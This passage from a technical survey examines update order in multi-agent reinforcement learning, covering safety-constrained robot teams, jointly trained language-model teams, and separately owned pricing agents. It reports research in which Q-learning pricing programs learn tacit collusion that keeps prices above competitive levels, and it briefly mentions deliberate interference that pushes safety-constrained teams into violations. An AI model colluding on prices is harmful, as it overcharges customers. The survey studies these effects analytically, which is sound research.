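Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, turns each limit into a penalty. Its agents also update in turn, using PPO's clipped objective with the advantage replaced by

A − λ · A_c

where A_c is the cost advantage. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never goes under zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". This is simpler than MACPO's constrained step because it needs no second derivatives.

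The price takes time to adjust. Suppose one learner controls the total draw x in a budget game where each unit earns 1 and the limit is 10. The learner raises x while λ is below 1 and lowers it while λ is above 1. Start with x = 10 and λ = 0, and let both change at the same rate in very small steps:

| Total draw x | Multiplier λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Drawing more costs nothing, so x rises |
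| 11 | 1 | x stops rising, but λ keeps going up |
| 10 | 2 | x is back at the limit, but the high price pushes it lower |
| 9 | 1 | x stops falling, and λ continues down to 0 |

The cycle then repeats. The total averages exactly 10 but is over budget half the time. This is the xy game from the previous section, with x − 10 and λ − 1 as the two players' choices. Larger simultaneous steps would make the swings grow, at least until λ reached its floor of zero, while alternating steps would keep them bounded.

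Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the swings to the multiplier, which adds up past violations and so peaks a quarter of a cycle after the violation does. They add two terms to the penalty, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. In the example, adding half of the current excess to the penalty is enough to make the swings die away.

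MAPPO-Lagrangian has a different kind of lag because its pseudocode resets the multipliers to zero each time an agent begins an update, then adjusts them over a fixed number of passes. Gu and colleagues used five passes and acknowledge that this can be too few early in training.

### When no penalty is right

Independent agents have a further problem that slower or better-tuned multipliers cannot solve. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a one-step game in which two agents share these rewards:

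| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both agents choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best safe policy is for each to choose 2 with probability 0.71, which gives a return of about 3.09.

No value of the multiplier λ leads the agents to the best safe mixture. If λ is below 1, the penalised return is highest when both always choose 2, where the safety cost is twice the limit. If λ is above 1, it is highest when both always choose 1, for a return of 3. At λ = 1, these two policies tie, and both have a higher penalised return than the best safe mixture. A single learner controlling both agents could meet the limit with a return of 3.5 by alternating between the two policies at random, but agents that choose independently can't coordinate their random choices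 this way.

Alatur and colleagues instead start from a feasible policy and change one agent's policy per round. Every agent finds its best safe improvement while the others stay fixed, but only the one that would gain the most switches. In the budget game, agent 2 would take the slack. Each switch raises the potential by more than a fixed amount, so the process must stop, at an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. Every policy along the way is feasible if the agents know the game exactly, but safe exploration requires further assumptions if they must learn the game from samples.

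*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) proves that independent learners can also reach an approximate equilibrium of this kind in expectation, without changing one agent at a time.

### Violations during training

Gu and colleagues tested both their algorithms on simulated robots, with each agent controlling part of the body. Each dangerous step counts as 1 toward the safety limit.

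| Task | What counts as dangerous | MACPO's cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | Coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppling | 0.2 |
| Longer robot (ManyAgent Ant) | The same | 1, or 10 in a winding corridor |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Coming within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two arms fitting a peg into a hole | The peg entering an unsafe area | 30 |

Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs to zero or close to it, while MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally had higher returns than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also beat MAPPO, which was trained without a safety limit. HAPPO, also trained without one, had the highest return on every task. Where the limit was 5 or 30, a cost near zero means that the agents stayed far below it, which may have reduced their returns.

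In these experiments, the robots started with unsafe policies, so they broke the limits early in training. The results therefore show how quickly the algorithms recovered, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee of safety at every iteration. MACPO's costs fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's were less stable at first.

Later work has found violations during training too. *Co2PO* (2026), in which agents warn one another when they predict danger, reports temporary violations early in training, although the final policies meet the cost limit. Meng and colleagues counted violations throughout training on tasks such as drone control and road junction management, and their method, TRIDENT, had 76.3% fewer than MACPO. TRIDENT updates agents in a fixed sequence and takes recovery steps, but it also uses known physics and a different way of learning discrete choices, so the reduction may not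 come from the updates.

Meng and colleagues prove that the total violation over K iterations grows no faster than √K, but not that violations disappear. Over a hundred times as many iterations, the total can grow tenfold, which would reduce the average per iteration to a tenth.

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound over T episodes for two competing players with a shared budget. Its measure of violation adds up the amounts above and below the budget and counts a negative total as zero, so cautious episodes cancel out unsafe ones. With a budget of 10, agents that alternated between 12 and 8 would have a total violation of zero after any even number of episodes.

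### Expected cost and individual episodes

A policy that satisfies its limit exactly can still have dangerous episodes, because the limit applies to an average across episodes. Ignoring discounting, the Ant limit of 0.2 allows a robot to be safe in 99% of episodes and spend 20 steps in danger in each of the rest. Since each dangerous step counts as 1, this limit ensures that at least 80% of episodes have no dangerous steps. A limit of 5 doesn't ensure any safe episodes, because every episode could include five dangerous steps.

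Rare accidents are also hard to detect from samples. Gu and colleagues' robot experiments used batches of 16,000 steps with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a batch could contain as few as 16 episodes. If the robot spends 20 steps in danger in 2% of episodes, its expected cost is 0.4, twice the limit, but about 72% of 16-episode batches would contain no accident. A line search on one of these batches could accept an unsafe policy. Zheng and colleagues warn that sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches prevent practical MACPO updates from guaranteeing safety on every trajectory.

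Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that deliberate interference can still push teams trained under safety constraints into violations. These teams are vulnerable partly because their agents rely on one another to stay within shared limits.

### Dividing responsibility for a joint cost

When agents share a penalty, they must also learn whose behaviour needs to change. Suppose three robots carry a load towards an obstacle. One may need to push sideways while the others keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all stop pushing.

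SafeDiSTL, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, divides the penalty among agents according to their influence. It penalizes the team only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the episode. It uses a differentiable model of the physics to calculate how sensitive the safety margin is to each agent's action. If the worst violation grows by 0.3 and three agents' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, their penalties are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.3. A single multiplier still responds to the team's undivided penalty.

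In a test with one obstacle, the trained teams had these results:

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL with equal penalties | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MACPO avoided the obstacle no more often than MAPPO, which ignored the constraint. The comparison with equal penalties is the most informative because the other methods also define the cost differently. It suggests that equal penalties made the robots cautious but unable to finish the task. Equal penalties did somewhat better, at 5.6%, with a different rule for adjusting the multiplier.

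Dividing the penalty did not help in every task. In a traffic-control task, SafeDiSTL and equal penalties both almost eliminated overcrowding, but SafeDiSTL allowed only 71.4% as many completed trips as MAPPO, while equal penalties allowed 78.6%. In the carrying task with three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided them in only 17.4% of episodes. SafeDiSTL measures how strongly an action affects the safety margin but not in which direction, so a robot steering the load away from danger can receive a large penalty.

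SafeDiSTL divides the learning signal among its agents but does not divide the slack in the safety limit. The agents share one policy network and update it together, and nothing ensures that their combined change stays within the limit. The reported safety rates come from evaluations after training.

### An argument for updating together

Constraints can also protect task performance rather than safety. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* rewards agents for exploring unfamiliar states, provided the team's return does not fall below that of a reference policy. Its method, EFXPLORER, gives each agent an exploration budget. At each step, it compares the action's advantage for the task with the agent's expected exploration reward beyond that budget, and trains the agent on whichever is smaller, so the agent learns to explore only where task performance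 is not suffering. The budget changes only when some rollouts beat a running standard for the task return.

This avoids a learned multiplier. In the paper's tests, a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a starting multiplier of 1 rather than 0.2 to keep the team's coordination from collapsing.

All the agents in EFXPLORER update simultaneously from the same reference policy. The EFXPLORER paper argues that one-by-one updates would keep shifting the joint policy within an iteration, which "fundamentally destabilizes the shared reference". But sequential methods can keep the reference fixed. HATRPO measures every agent's change from the joint policy at the start of the stage and uses probability ratios to account for earlier updates. The EFXPLORER paper suggests a similar correction as future work, so it has not tested a sequential version.

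Keeping a common reference also doesn't ensure that the combined update preserves the return. The paper bounds the error in the predicted return by

4γ · N · α · max|A| / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of agents and α is the largest policy change by any agent, in total variation. For ten agents with γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and advantages of at most 1, the error could be 39.6, while the largest gain the surrogate could predict is 20. As with the linear penalties discussed earlier, smaller steps would not help. A tighter bound could, but it would still have to limit the agents' combined change.

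## How does update order affect teams of language models trained together?

Language models can work as a team by dividing a task into roles. For example, a solver writes an answer, and a checker either accepts it or sends it back for another try. Both read and add messages to a shared text containing the task and every message so far. This is a Markov game in which the shared text is the state, a whole message is an action, and a role's policy gives a probability for each possible message. The roles usually share one reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the theory of cooperative teams applies.

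Suppose the solver's first attempt is right 60% of the time. The checker accepts every right answer and sends back half of the wrong ones. The solver's second attempt is then right 20% of the time. The team succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.64.

| Change | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solver gets 50% of second attempts right | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Checker sends back 90% of wrong answers | 0.672 | 0.032 |
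| Both | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Together, the two changes gain 0.048 more than the sum of their separate gains. This extra gain is the cross term from the product game, and it is positive here because catching errors helps more when the solver can correct them. But suppose the checker learns from rollouts that the team gathered before the solver improved. In those rollouts, sending back a wrong answer raises the chance of success by 0.2, but with the improved solver it raises it by 0.5.

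### Shared and separate weights

When agents share weights, one model plays every role, such as solver and checker, and only its instructions differ. Updating the model on the solver's messages also changes the checker, so the guarantee for sequential updates doesn't apply.

With separate weights, each role has its own model, or its own adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model). Developers must then choose whether to update the roles together or in turn. They can also train one role and freeze the rest, which removes the non-stationarity altogether. The developers of Kimi K2.5 froze its sub-agents partly to avoid unstable training, according to Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*

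Many systems train the roles together. For example, AT-GRPO, from *Stronger-MAS* (2025), adapts GRPO to teams by comparing attempts separately for each agent and turn. It alternates between running the team to collect data and training on that data, but it does not alternate between agents. The agents act one after another in its planning and game tasks and in parallel in its programming and mathematics tasks, but this is the order in which they act, not the order in which they are updated. Whether shared or separate weights worked better depended on the task and the size of the model.

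### Three workflows

Zeng and colleagues compared shared and separate weights in three workflows:

- **Eval-Opt:** A generator writes an answer, and an evaluator gives a verdict and a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem.
- **Voting:** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Orch-Workers:** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

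The study used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, in 36 runs. All roles learned from the same episodes and received the reward for the final answer. In the runs with separate weights, each type of role had its own adapter, so the three voters still shared one.

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that the 1.7-billion-parameter models solved, using separate weights for the workflows.

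| Arrangement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| Eval-Opt | 28.7 | 57.6 |
| Voting | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| Orch-Workers | 32.1 | 55.5 |

Zeng and colleagues found that training improved every workflow, but training the roles together was often unnecessary. A model trained alone and then used in every role matched or beat the jointly trained Voting and Orch-Workers teams. Only Eval-Opt with separate weights outperformed it, on mathematics at all three model sizes and on programming at the two smaller ones.

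Eval-Opt's advantage came from a strategy that needs both roles. At 1.7 billion parameters, the trained evaluator sent back about 90% of the wrong first attempts that had run out of space, but only 2 of the 99 wrong attempts that were complete. It had learned to spot unfinished work rather than mistakes. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and to complete the others when asked again. Each behaviour makes the other more valuable, because leaving an answer unfinished helps only if the evaluator sends it back and the generator can then complete it.

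At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator. Some of the team's advantage came from having more room to write, since a single model with a higher length limit closed most of the gap at those sizes.

### Two causes of instability

Teams with shared weights usually learned more slowly, which Zeng and colleagues attributed partly to unequal gradient contributions from each role. Their training method averages the loss over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each message, so a short verdict counts as much as a solution thousands of tokens long. On mathematics problems, the role that made the final decision contributed much more than its proportional share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. A likely reason is that token gradients cancel more when averaged over a long solution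 than over a short message.

In one Voting run, Zeng and colleagues gave longer messages more weight. The shared model then learned almost as fast as the separate models, reached about the same peak and, like them, later declined.

The main problem with separate weights was that some teams got worse after reaching their peak. On mathematics, this happened to the Voting and Orch-Workers teams at the two larger sizes, and the outputs of the voters and workers became more random. The voters produced three times as many messages as the aggregator, so the training software gave their adapter three optimiser steps for every one that the aggregator took. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline without slowing learning. Accuracy rose past the previous peak and ended above that of the model trained alone.

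These experiments suggest that when a team improves and then declines, the cause is something other than non-stationarity, although the pattern resembles it. A single generator trained without teammates also declined, so the problem doesn't require other learning agents. One Eval-Opt run, which had no voters or workers, declined late in training too, so extra optimiser steps do not explain every case.

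Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once and treated differences of less than about two percentage points as ties. The runs also used different amounts of computation. Since all roles learned from the same episodes, the study can't show whether updating them in turn would have helped.

### Separate critics

Non-stationarity can also affect the critics that guide the agents' learning. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models that write their responses in parallel without seeing each other's. The two models had separate weights and updated together. The researchers compared a central critic, which reads both agents' conversation histories, with separate critics that each read only one. They also tested MAGRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several sampled responses.

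| Task | MAGRPO | Separate critics | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts (score) | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts (score) | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Programming (% of tests passed) | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft, building words (% match) | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft, building a house under attack (% match) | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

These results are averages over five runs. All three methods did well on the writing tasks, which are short and give detailed rewards. Separate critics fell behind on programming, which has sparse rewards, and on the Minecraft tasks, which last four turns.

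Liu and colleagues attribute the Minecraft failures to non-stationarity that builds up over the four turns. A critic predicts the return from what its agent has seen, but that return also depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. Their explanation for the programming task is that a single wrong token can break a program and make the reward drop suddenly.

A central critic is still affected by non-stationarity. If robot B in the crate game stops lifting, a critic trained on the old policies will be wrong even if it observes both robots. The central critic's other advantage is that its input includes what both agents have written. A separate critic would lack this information even if the other agent never changed. Freezing one agent while the other learned would show how much of the gap comes from non-stationarity, but both agents learn throughout the published comparison.

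MAGRPO had a different problem with long tasks. It samples several responses at every turn and continues from each one, so the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of turns. Two agents that each sample four responses per turn need 680 calls for a four-turn episode. In Minecraft, Liu and colleagues sampled two responses per turn, which needs 60 calls but gives noisier estimates.

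### Sequential Agent Tuning

Sequential Agent Tuning (SAT) applies the trust-region approach to language models with separate weights. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, update the agents one after another and limit each agent's KL divergence from its old policy. Their improvement bound is

J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σᵢ [ Lᵢ − ζᵢ / (1 − γ) − √2 · γ · M · √δᵢ / (1 − γ)² ]

Lᵢ is the gain that agent i's surrogate objective predicts, given the earlier updates. ζᵢ is the error in the estimated advantages, M is the largest absolute advantage and δᵢ is the agent's KL limit. The bound holds for any update order if the agents choose their messages independently given the shared text and each agent stays within its KL limit in every possible state. The bound's value can still depend on the order.

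This bound is too loose to guarantee monotonic improvement in most settings, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a guarantee. The KL limit also restricts the predicted gain, which is at most √2 · M · √δᵢ / (1 − γ) after subtracting the estimation error. The last term in the bound, the penalty, is γ/(1 − γ) times as large as this maximum, so the right-hand side can't be positive if γ is one half or more. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible gain. Smaller steps don't help, because the maximum gain and the penalty both shrink in proportion to √δᵢ. The linear penalties for simultaneous updates have the same weakness, which the quadratic penalty from Kuba and colleagues avoids.

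SAT's algorithm also differs from its theory. The theory evaluates each agent on data from the partly updated team, but the algorithm gathers rollouts once per stage and reuses them. It corrects for earlier updates with probability ratios capped at 1, much as Le and Ta do for HAPPO, and the resulting error is included in ζᵢ. The theory also requires every state to meet a KL limit, while the algorithm checks that most of the sampled states do.

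The paper's best-known result is that a team of three 4-billion-parameter agents beat Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, by 3.9% on average on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's own figures contradict this:

| Model or team | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Three 4B agents, according to the text | 70.3% | 63.4% |
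| Three 4B agents, according to the results table | 86.3% | 76.7% |

The text attributes the higher pair of scores to a team of three 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and the paper's later experiments start from an average that matches the lower pair. The 4B team therefore probably scored about ten points below Qwen3-32B, roughly level with a team of three 8B models trained to debate with a judge, which scored 71.1% and 61.7%.

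None of SAT's reported baselines is the same team with simultaneous updates, so the results do not show what taking turns contributed.

### Replacing one agent

A team whose models have separate weights can replace one of them with a better model. This is an extreme case of non-stationarity for the other agents, because a teammate's entire policy changes at once.

Xie and colleagues claim that SAT lets any agent be upgraded without retraining the others, and that a stronger model improves the performance bound. Before the new model joins, SAT blends the new model's probabilities with the old agent's until the result is within a KL limit of the old policy. Suppose the old agent chooses the better of two messages half the time, and the new model chooses it 90% of the time. With a KL limit of 0.01, the blended agent chooses it only about 57% of the time. The limit protects the team from a sudden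 change, but most of the upgrade's benefit has to come from later training.

SAT training continued after each replacement, so the experiments do not test whether an upgrade works when the other agents stay unchanged. Replacing two of the three 4B agents with 8B models raised the average score by 10.4 points, compared with 10.0 when the same mixed team was trained from scratch. A larger model did not always help, since replacing one agent with an 8B Llama model lowered the score by 0.6 points.

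Two of the same researchers also worked on TeamTR, which gathers new rollouts after every agent's update. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, tested a replacement halfway through training. The team had three Qwen2.5 models, and the researchers replaced the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, with Qwen3-8B. A direct swap immediately cost the team 18.3 percentage points on AIME 2024. The researchers then added one fix at a time:

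| Preparation for the swap | Immediate drop (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Also turn off visible reasoning | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Also standardise the format of tool calls | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Also align the new agent with the old one | 2.9 | 85.3% |

A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the task. For the alignment step, the researchers trained the new agent to imitate the old one on 500 sample texts until the KL divergence between the two agents was within the limit.

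The first three fixes account for 12.1 of the 15.4 points recovered, although according to the main text, alignment removed most of the drop. Much of the drop therefore came from mismatched formats rather than differences in skill or strategy. Alignment had more effect on the final result, which it raised by 8.5 points.

TeamTR's guarantee for replacements is also weaker than SAT's. The usual improvement bound applies again only to updates made after the swap, and Xie and colleagues say the swap itself may lower the return. This claim is more defensible than SAT's, since a model that performs better alone can still be a worse teammate. Alignment doesn't rule out a drop in return, because it limits the KL divergence only on the sample texts, and the team may later produce different ones.

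TeamTR limits the average KL divergence over the texts that the team produces, which is easier to measure than SAT's limit, which must hold in every possible state. But TeamTR's theorem covers only teams in which one agent writes at a time. The penalty in its bound has the same form as SAT's, so it too cannot guarantee improvement when γ is one half or more. The TeamTR paper recommends treating the calculated bound as a training diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee.

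### Has anyone compared the schedules directly?

No controlled comparison of simultaneous and sequential training at equal compute has turned up for language-model teams. The TeamTR paper comes closest. Its "Joint Update" run used 145.1 million tokens, compared with 158.3 million for TeamTR and 142.5 million for sequential training that reuses old rollouts, but the results tables omit the joint run's accuracy.

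With three 8B agents, TeamTR scored 88.1% on AIME 2024 when it gathered new rollouts between updates, while a version that reused old rollouts scored 71.1%. This is evidence for gathering new data between updates. Because both methods update the agents one at a time, it is not evidence that doing so is better than updating them together.

Xie and colleagues also varied the order in which TeamTR's agents update. Accuracy was 87.2% with a fixed order, 86.9% with the reverse order and 87.5% with a random order, differences well within the variation between runs. But in SeeUPO, Hu and colleagues found that a random order did much worse than updating from the last turn to the first. These results need not conflict, because SeeUPO's turns share one set of weights, while TeamTR's agents have separate weights, small KL limits and new data for each update. Small steps also make order less important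 in the product game.

A fair test of the two schedules would start from the same models with separate weights and give both schedules the same number of tokens. It would also match the number of optimiser steps for each role, since Zeng and colleagues found that extra steps alone can cause a decline. Matching tokens puts sequential training with fresh rollouts at a disadvantage because, with three agents, each must learn from batches a third of the size. Whether the fresher data makes up for the noise from smaller batches probably depends on how much each update changes the texts that the other agents read.

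## What if separately owned agents update with no shared schedule?

A developer who trains a whole team of agents decides when each one updates and what data it learns from. No single party makes those decisions for the pricing programs of two competing shops, or for personal assistants that book the same restaurant for different people. Each owner trains or replaces its own agent when it likes, usually without telling the others.

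When separately owned agents update with no shared schedule, four assumptions behind the cooperative guarantees fail. The agents no longer share a reward. They have no common update order, so two owners may update at once, or one may update ten times while the other doesn't update at all. They can't read one another's policies and often see only one another's actions. And no one sets a joint limit on how much their policies change.

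| Guarantee for a cooperative team | What separate ownership removes |
|---|---|
| Agent-by-agent policy iteration | The shared reward, the turns, and knowledge of the earlier agents' new actions |
| HATRPO's theorem and mirror learning | The shared reward, the turns, and the earlier agents' probability ratios |
| Simultaneous updates with a penalty on each agent's change | The shared reward, the joint advantages, and the common starting policy |
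| Small simultaneous gradient steps | The shared reward, and the agreement to keep every step small |
| Sequential updates under a shared safety limit | The shared reward, the turns, and the running total of the slack |

An owner can apply the single-agent trust-region theorem to its own return only if every other agent stays the same from the moment it collects data until it updates. The guarantee then holds until another owner changes its agent. In potential games, exact best replies made one at a time still converge if every agent keeps getting turns.

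A weaker bound, which is not in any of the papers discussed here, needs no shared reward, order or access. For any agent i,

|Jᵢ(new) − Jᵢ(old)| ≤ 2MᵢS / (1 − γ)

S is the sum of all the agents' policy changes, each measured by its largest total variation in any state, and Mᵢ is the largest absolute joint advantage, calculated from agent i's rewards. Under the old policies, the expected joint advantage is zero in every state. Changing the policies by S can move it by at most 2MᵢS, and summing that limit over the discounted steps gives the bound. If γ is 0.9, Mᵢ is 1 and ten agents each change by 0.01, agent i's return can fall by at most 2. The bound limits how far the return can fall but doesn't guarantee improvement, and the limit grows with each agent that changes its policy.

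*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors, meaning that systems adapting to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable. These dynamics also include cycles, chaos, phase transitions (in which a gradual change in the parts suddenly changes the whole) and distributional shift (in which agents meet conditions unlike those they trained in). The xy game is a simple example of a cycle. The report is mainly a taxonomy, and it calls for new methods to find out how likely and how severe such risks are.

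### Three ways an agent can change

A pricing program that adjusts its estimates after every sale is learning continuously. The theory of policy updates describes this kind of change, but many of its results require someone to coordinate the learners. Even the results for agents that learn at very different speeds require someone to set those speeds.

In the theory, replacing a model with a new version counts as one very large update, so the definitions still apply but the bounds are almost uninformative. Developers who replace one member of a trained team can first align the new model with the old one, but a competitor has no reason to do this. Agents with different owners may also change at the same time without their owners intending it. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, and warn that a developer's update to a model could inadvertently connect or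 disconnect a vast number of agents and applications that depend on that model.

A language model can also adapt within a conversation while its weights stay fixed. For example, it may spend less after another agent tells it that the budget is nearly gone. The theory of policy updates does not describe this change, because the conversation is part of the state and the model's policy stays the same. The other agents face a stationary agent with memory, although it will look non-stationary to any agent that ignores the conversation. Rewriting an agent's standing instructions is closer to replacing the model, since it changes how the agent responds to every conversation.

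### What pricing algorithms learn from

Pricing is the best-studied case of separately owned learners. The usual experiment uses Q-learning, in which a program stores an estimated value for each price, normally charges the price with the highest estimate, and adjusts its estimates towards the profits it observes. A rise in the firms' joint return harms customers here, and the worry is that programs will learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners.

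Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated firms that sell identical goods at a cost of 2 per unit. Customers buy from the cheapest firm and pay at most 10, and firms tied for the lowest price split the sales. One type of pricing program updates only the value of the price it charged. The other also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given its rivals' prices.

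| Setting | Median final price, learning only from the price charged | Median final price, learning from all prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, only current profit counts | 8.39 | 2.13 |
| Three firms, only current profit counts | 2.84 | 2.13 |
| Five firms, only current profit counts | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Two firms, future profit counts and programs see the last prices | 10.00 | 6.25 |

In the first row, the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13. Suppose both firms charge 8 and earn 3 each. Either could earn 5.9 by charging 7.9 instead. But if a program tried 7.9 earlier, when its rival charged even less, it earned nothing, and its stored value for that price may still be low, which gives it no reason to try 7.9 again. A program that calculates the profit from every price finds the better price at once.

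Asker and colleagues call the first type of learning "asynchronous" and the second "synchronous", but these terms do not refer to update order. In both versions, every firm sets a price and learns in every period, so the experiment shows that prices depend on what the programs learn from.

Fairly crude knowledge of demand also helped. When two firms that valued only current profit learned from the price charged and assumed that demand falls as prices rise, final prices were between 2.03 and 3.84. But firms have little reason to adopt the better method, learning from all prices. Prices fell to the competitive level if even one of the two firms used it, so a firm never did worse by choosing the simpler program.

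### When firms change prices at different times

Prices can move at different times even if nobody is learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers can change prices more often than their rivals and respond to them automatically. In its model, simple pricing rules of this kind can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that charged $249 a month to react to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 to reprice hourly. If the faster firm matches every price cut, the slower firm is cheaper for only 90 seconds of each hour (2.5% of the time), so it gains little by cutting its price.

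Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, combined irregular timing with learning. Two Q-learning firms reprice at random moments, and the researchers set the probability that both do so at once. The effect depended on what each program could see:

- Programs that saw no prices kept them high when they always repriced together, provided they rarely experimented with random prices. When they never repriced together, prices were close to competitive.
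- Programs that saw the rival's average price since their own last change also needed frequent joint repricing to keep prices high.
- Programs that saw the rival's current price kept prices high at every level of synchrony.

Conjeaud and colleagues explain the first result with a cycle. When both firms charge low prices, their estimates for those prices fall together, and both switch back to high prices at once. If they reprice separately, the first to raise its price loses customers to the other and soon lowers it again. In the simulation, each program updates its estimates when it reprices, so the design cannot separate the effect of when the programs learn from the effect of when they change prices. A test could separate the two by having both firms reprice together but update their estimates at different times.

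Klein (2020) found in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learning firms can learn to collude in a sequential pricing game, so taking turns is not enough to prevent high prices.

Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* comes closest to varying only the timing of learning. Both firms set prices in every period, but one starts learning while the other still follows a fixed rule. If the rule is to match the rival's last price, the learner can raise both prices by raising its own, and it does best at the monopoly price. Xu proves that adopting a learning program never lowers either firm's price if the learner fully discovers the rule and gives enough weight to future profit, and if the rule never sets a price above the rival's or lowers its price when the rival's rises. In Xu's simulations, prices could rise or fall when the second firm later adopted a learning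 program, but they stayed above the competitive level.

### When an agent meets a new counterpart

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested what happens when a trained program meets a rival it has never seen. They trained pairs of Q-learning firms until their prices settled, which took over two million rounds on average. They then stopped the programs from learning and matched firms from different pairs. Costs and demand were the same as in training, and the pairs' training had differed only in the random numbers used.

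On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the original pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87, and the new pairs scored about 0. Each program had learned to cooperate with one particular rival, and the new rival punished price cuts and returned to high prices in a different way. When the programs could keep learning, they restored much of the collusion, but this took a long time.

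Asker and colleagues found a smaller drop. Among programs that learned only from the price charged, the average market price was 9.08 in the original pairs and 4.73 over the first 10,000 periods of new pairings with fixed policies. When the programs kept learning, it was 6.29.

These experiments are the most direct evidence on replacement across owners. The loss of coordination was good for customers here, but depending on a familiar partner would be a weakness where people want the agents to cooperate. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that this dependence is avoidable. Programs given only their own last price learned simpler policies, which worked just as well with programs they had not trained with. At some cost levels, those policies kept prices high.

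### Poor coordination without learning

Separately owned agents can also do badly when none of them learns. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested ready-made language models in 77 scenarios where users compete for a shared resource. The study did not train the models, so their policies stayed fixed and they adapted only within an episode. The results are therefore not evidence about update order.

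One study compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In a test where the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. The single agent also saw every user's request, so the gap reflects the team members' more limited information as well as their commitments to different users.

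Some failures did involve timing. In group orders and bookings, one user's special request almost always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but often too late for that agent to read it before checkout. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. A platform can impose such a rule without controlling how anyone trains their agents. In a clinic-booking task, better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

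### What owners could do

Owners could stagger their releases so that only one agent changes at a time. The others could then gather fresh data before responding, which brings each of them closer to the single-agent case. Staggering would also make it easier to trace a problem to the release that caused it. Hammond and colleagues suggest gradual deployment of model updates as one way to reduce correlated failures, but they do not test it. Xu's results show that staggering doesn't ensure a good outcome. It doesn't ensure convergence either, since one of the linear-quadratic games diverged when three agents took turns in the wrong order.

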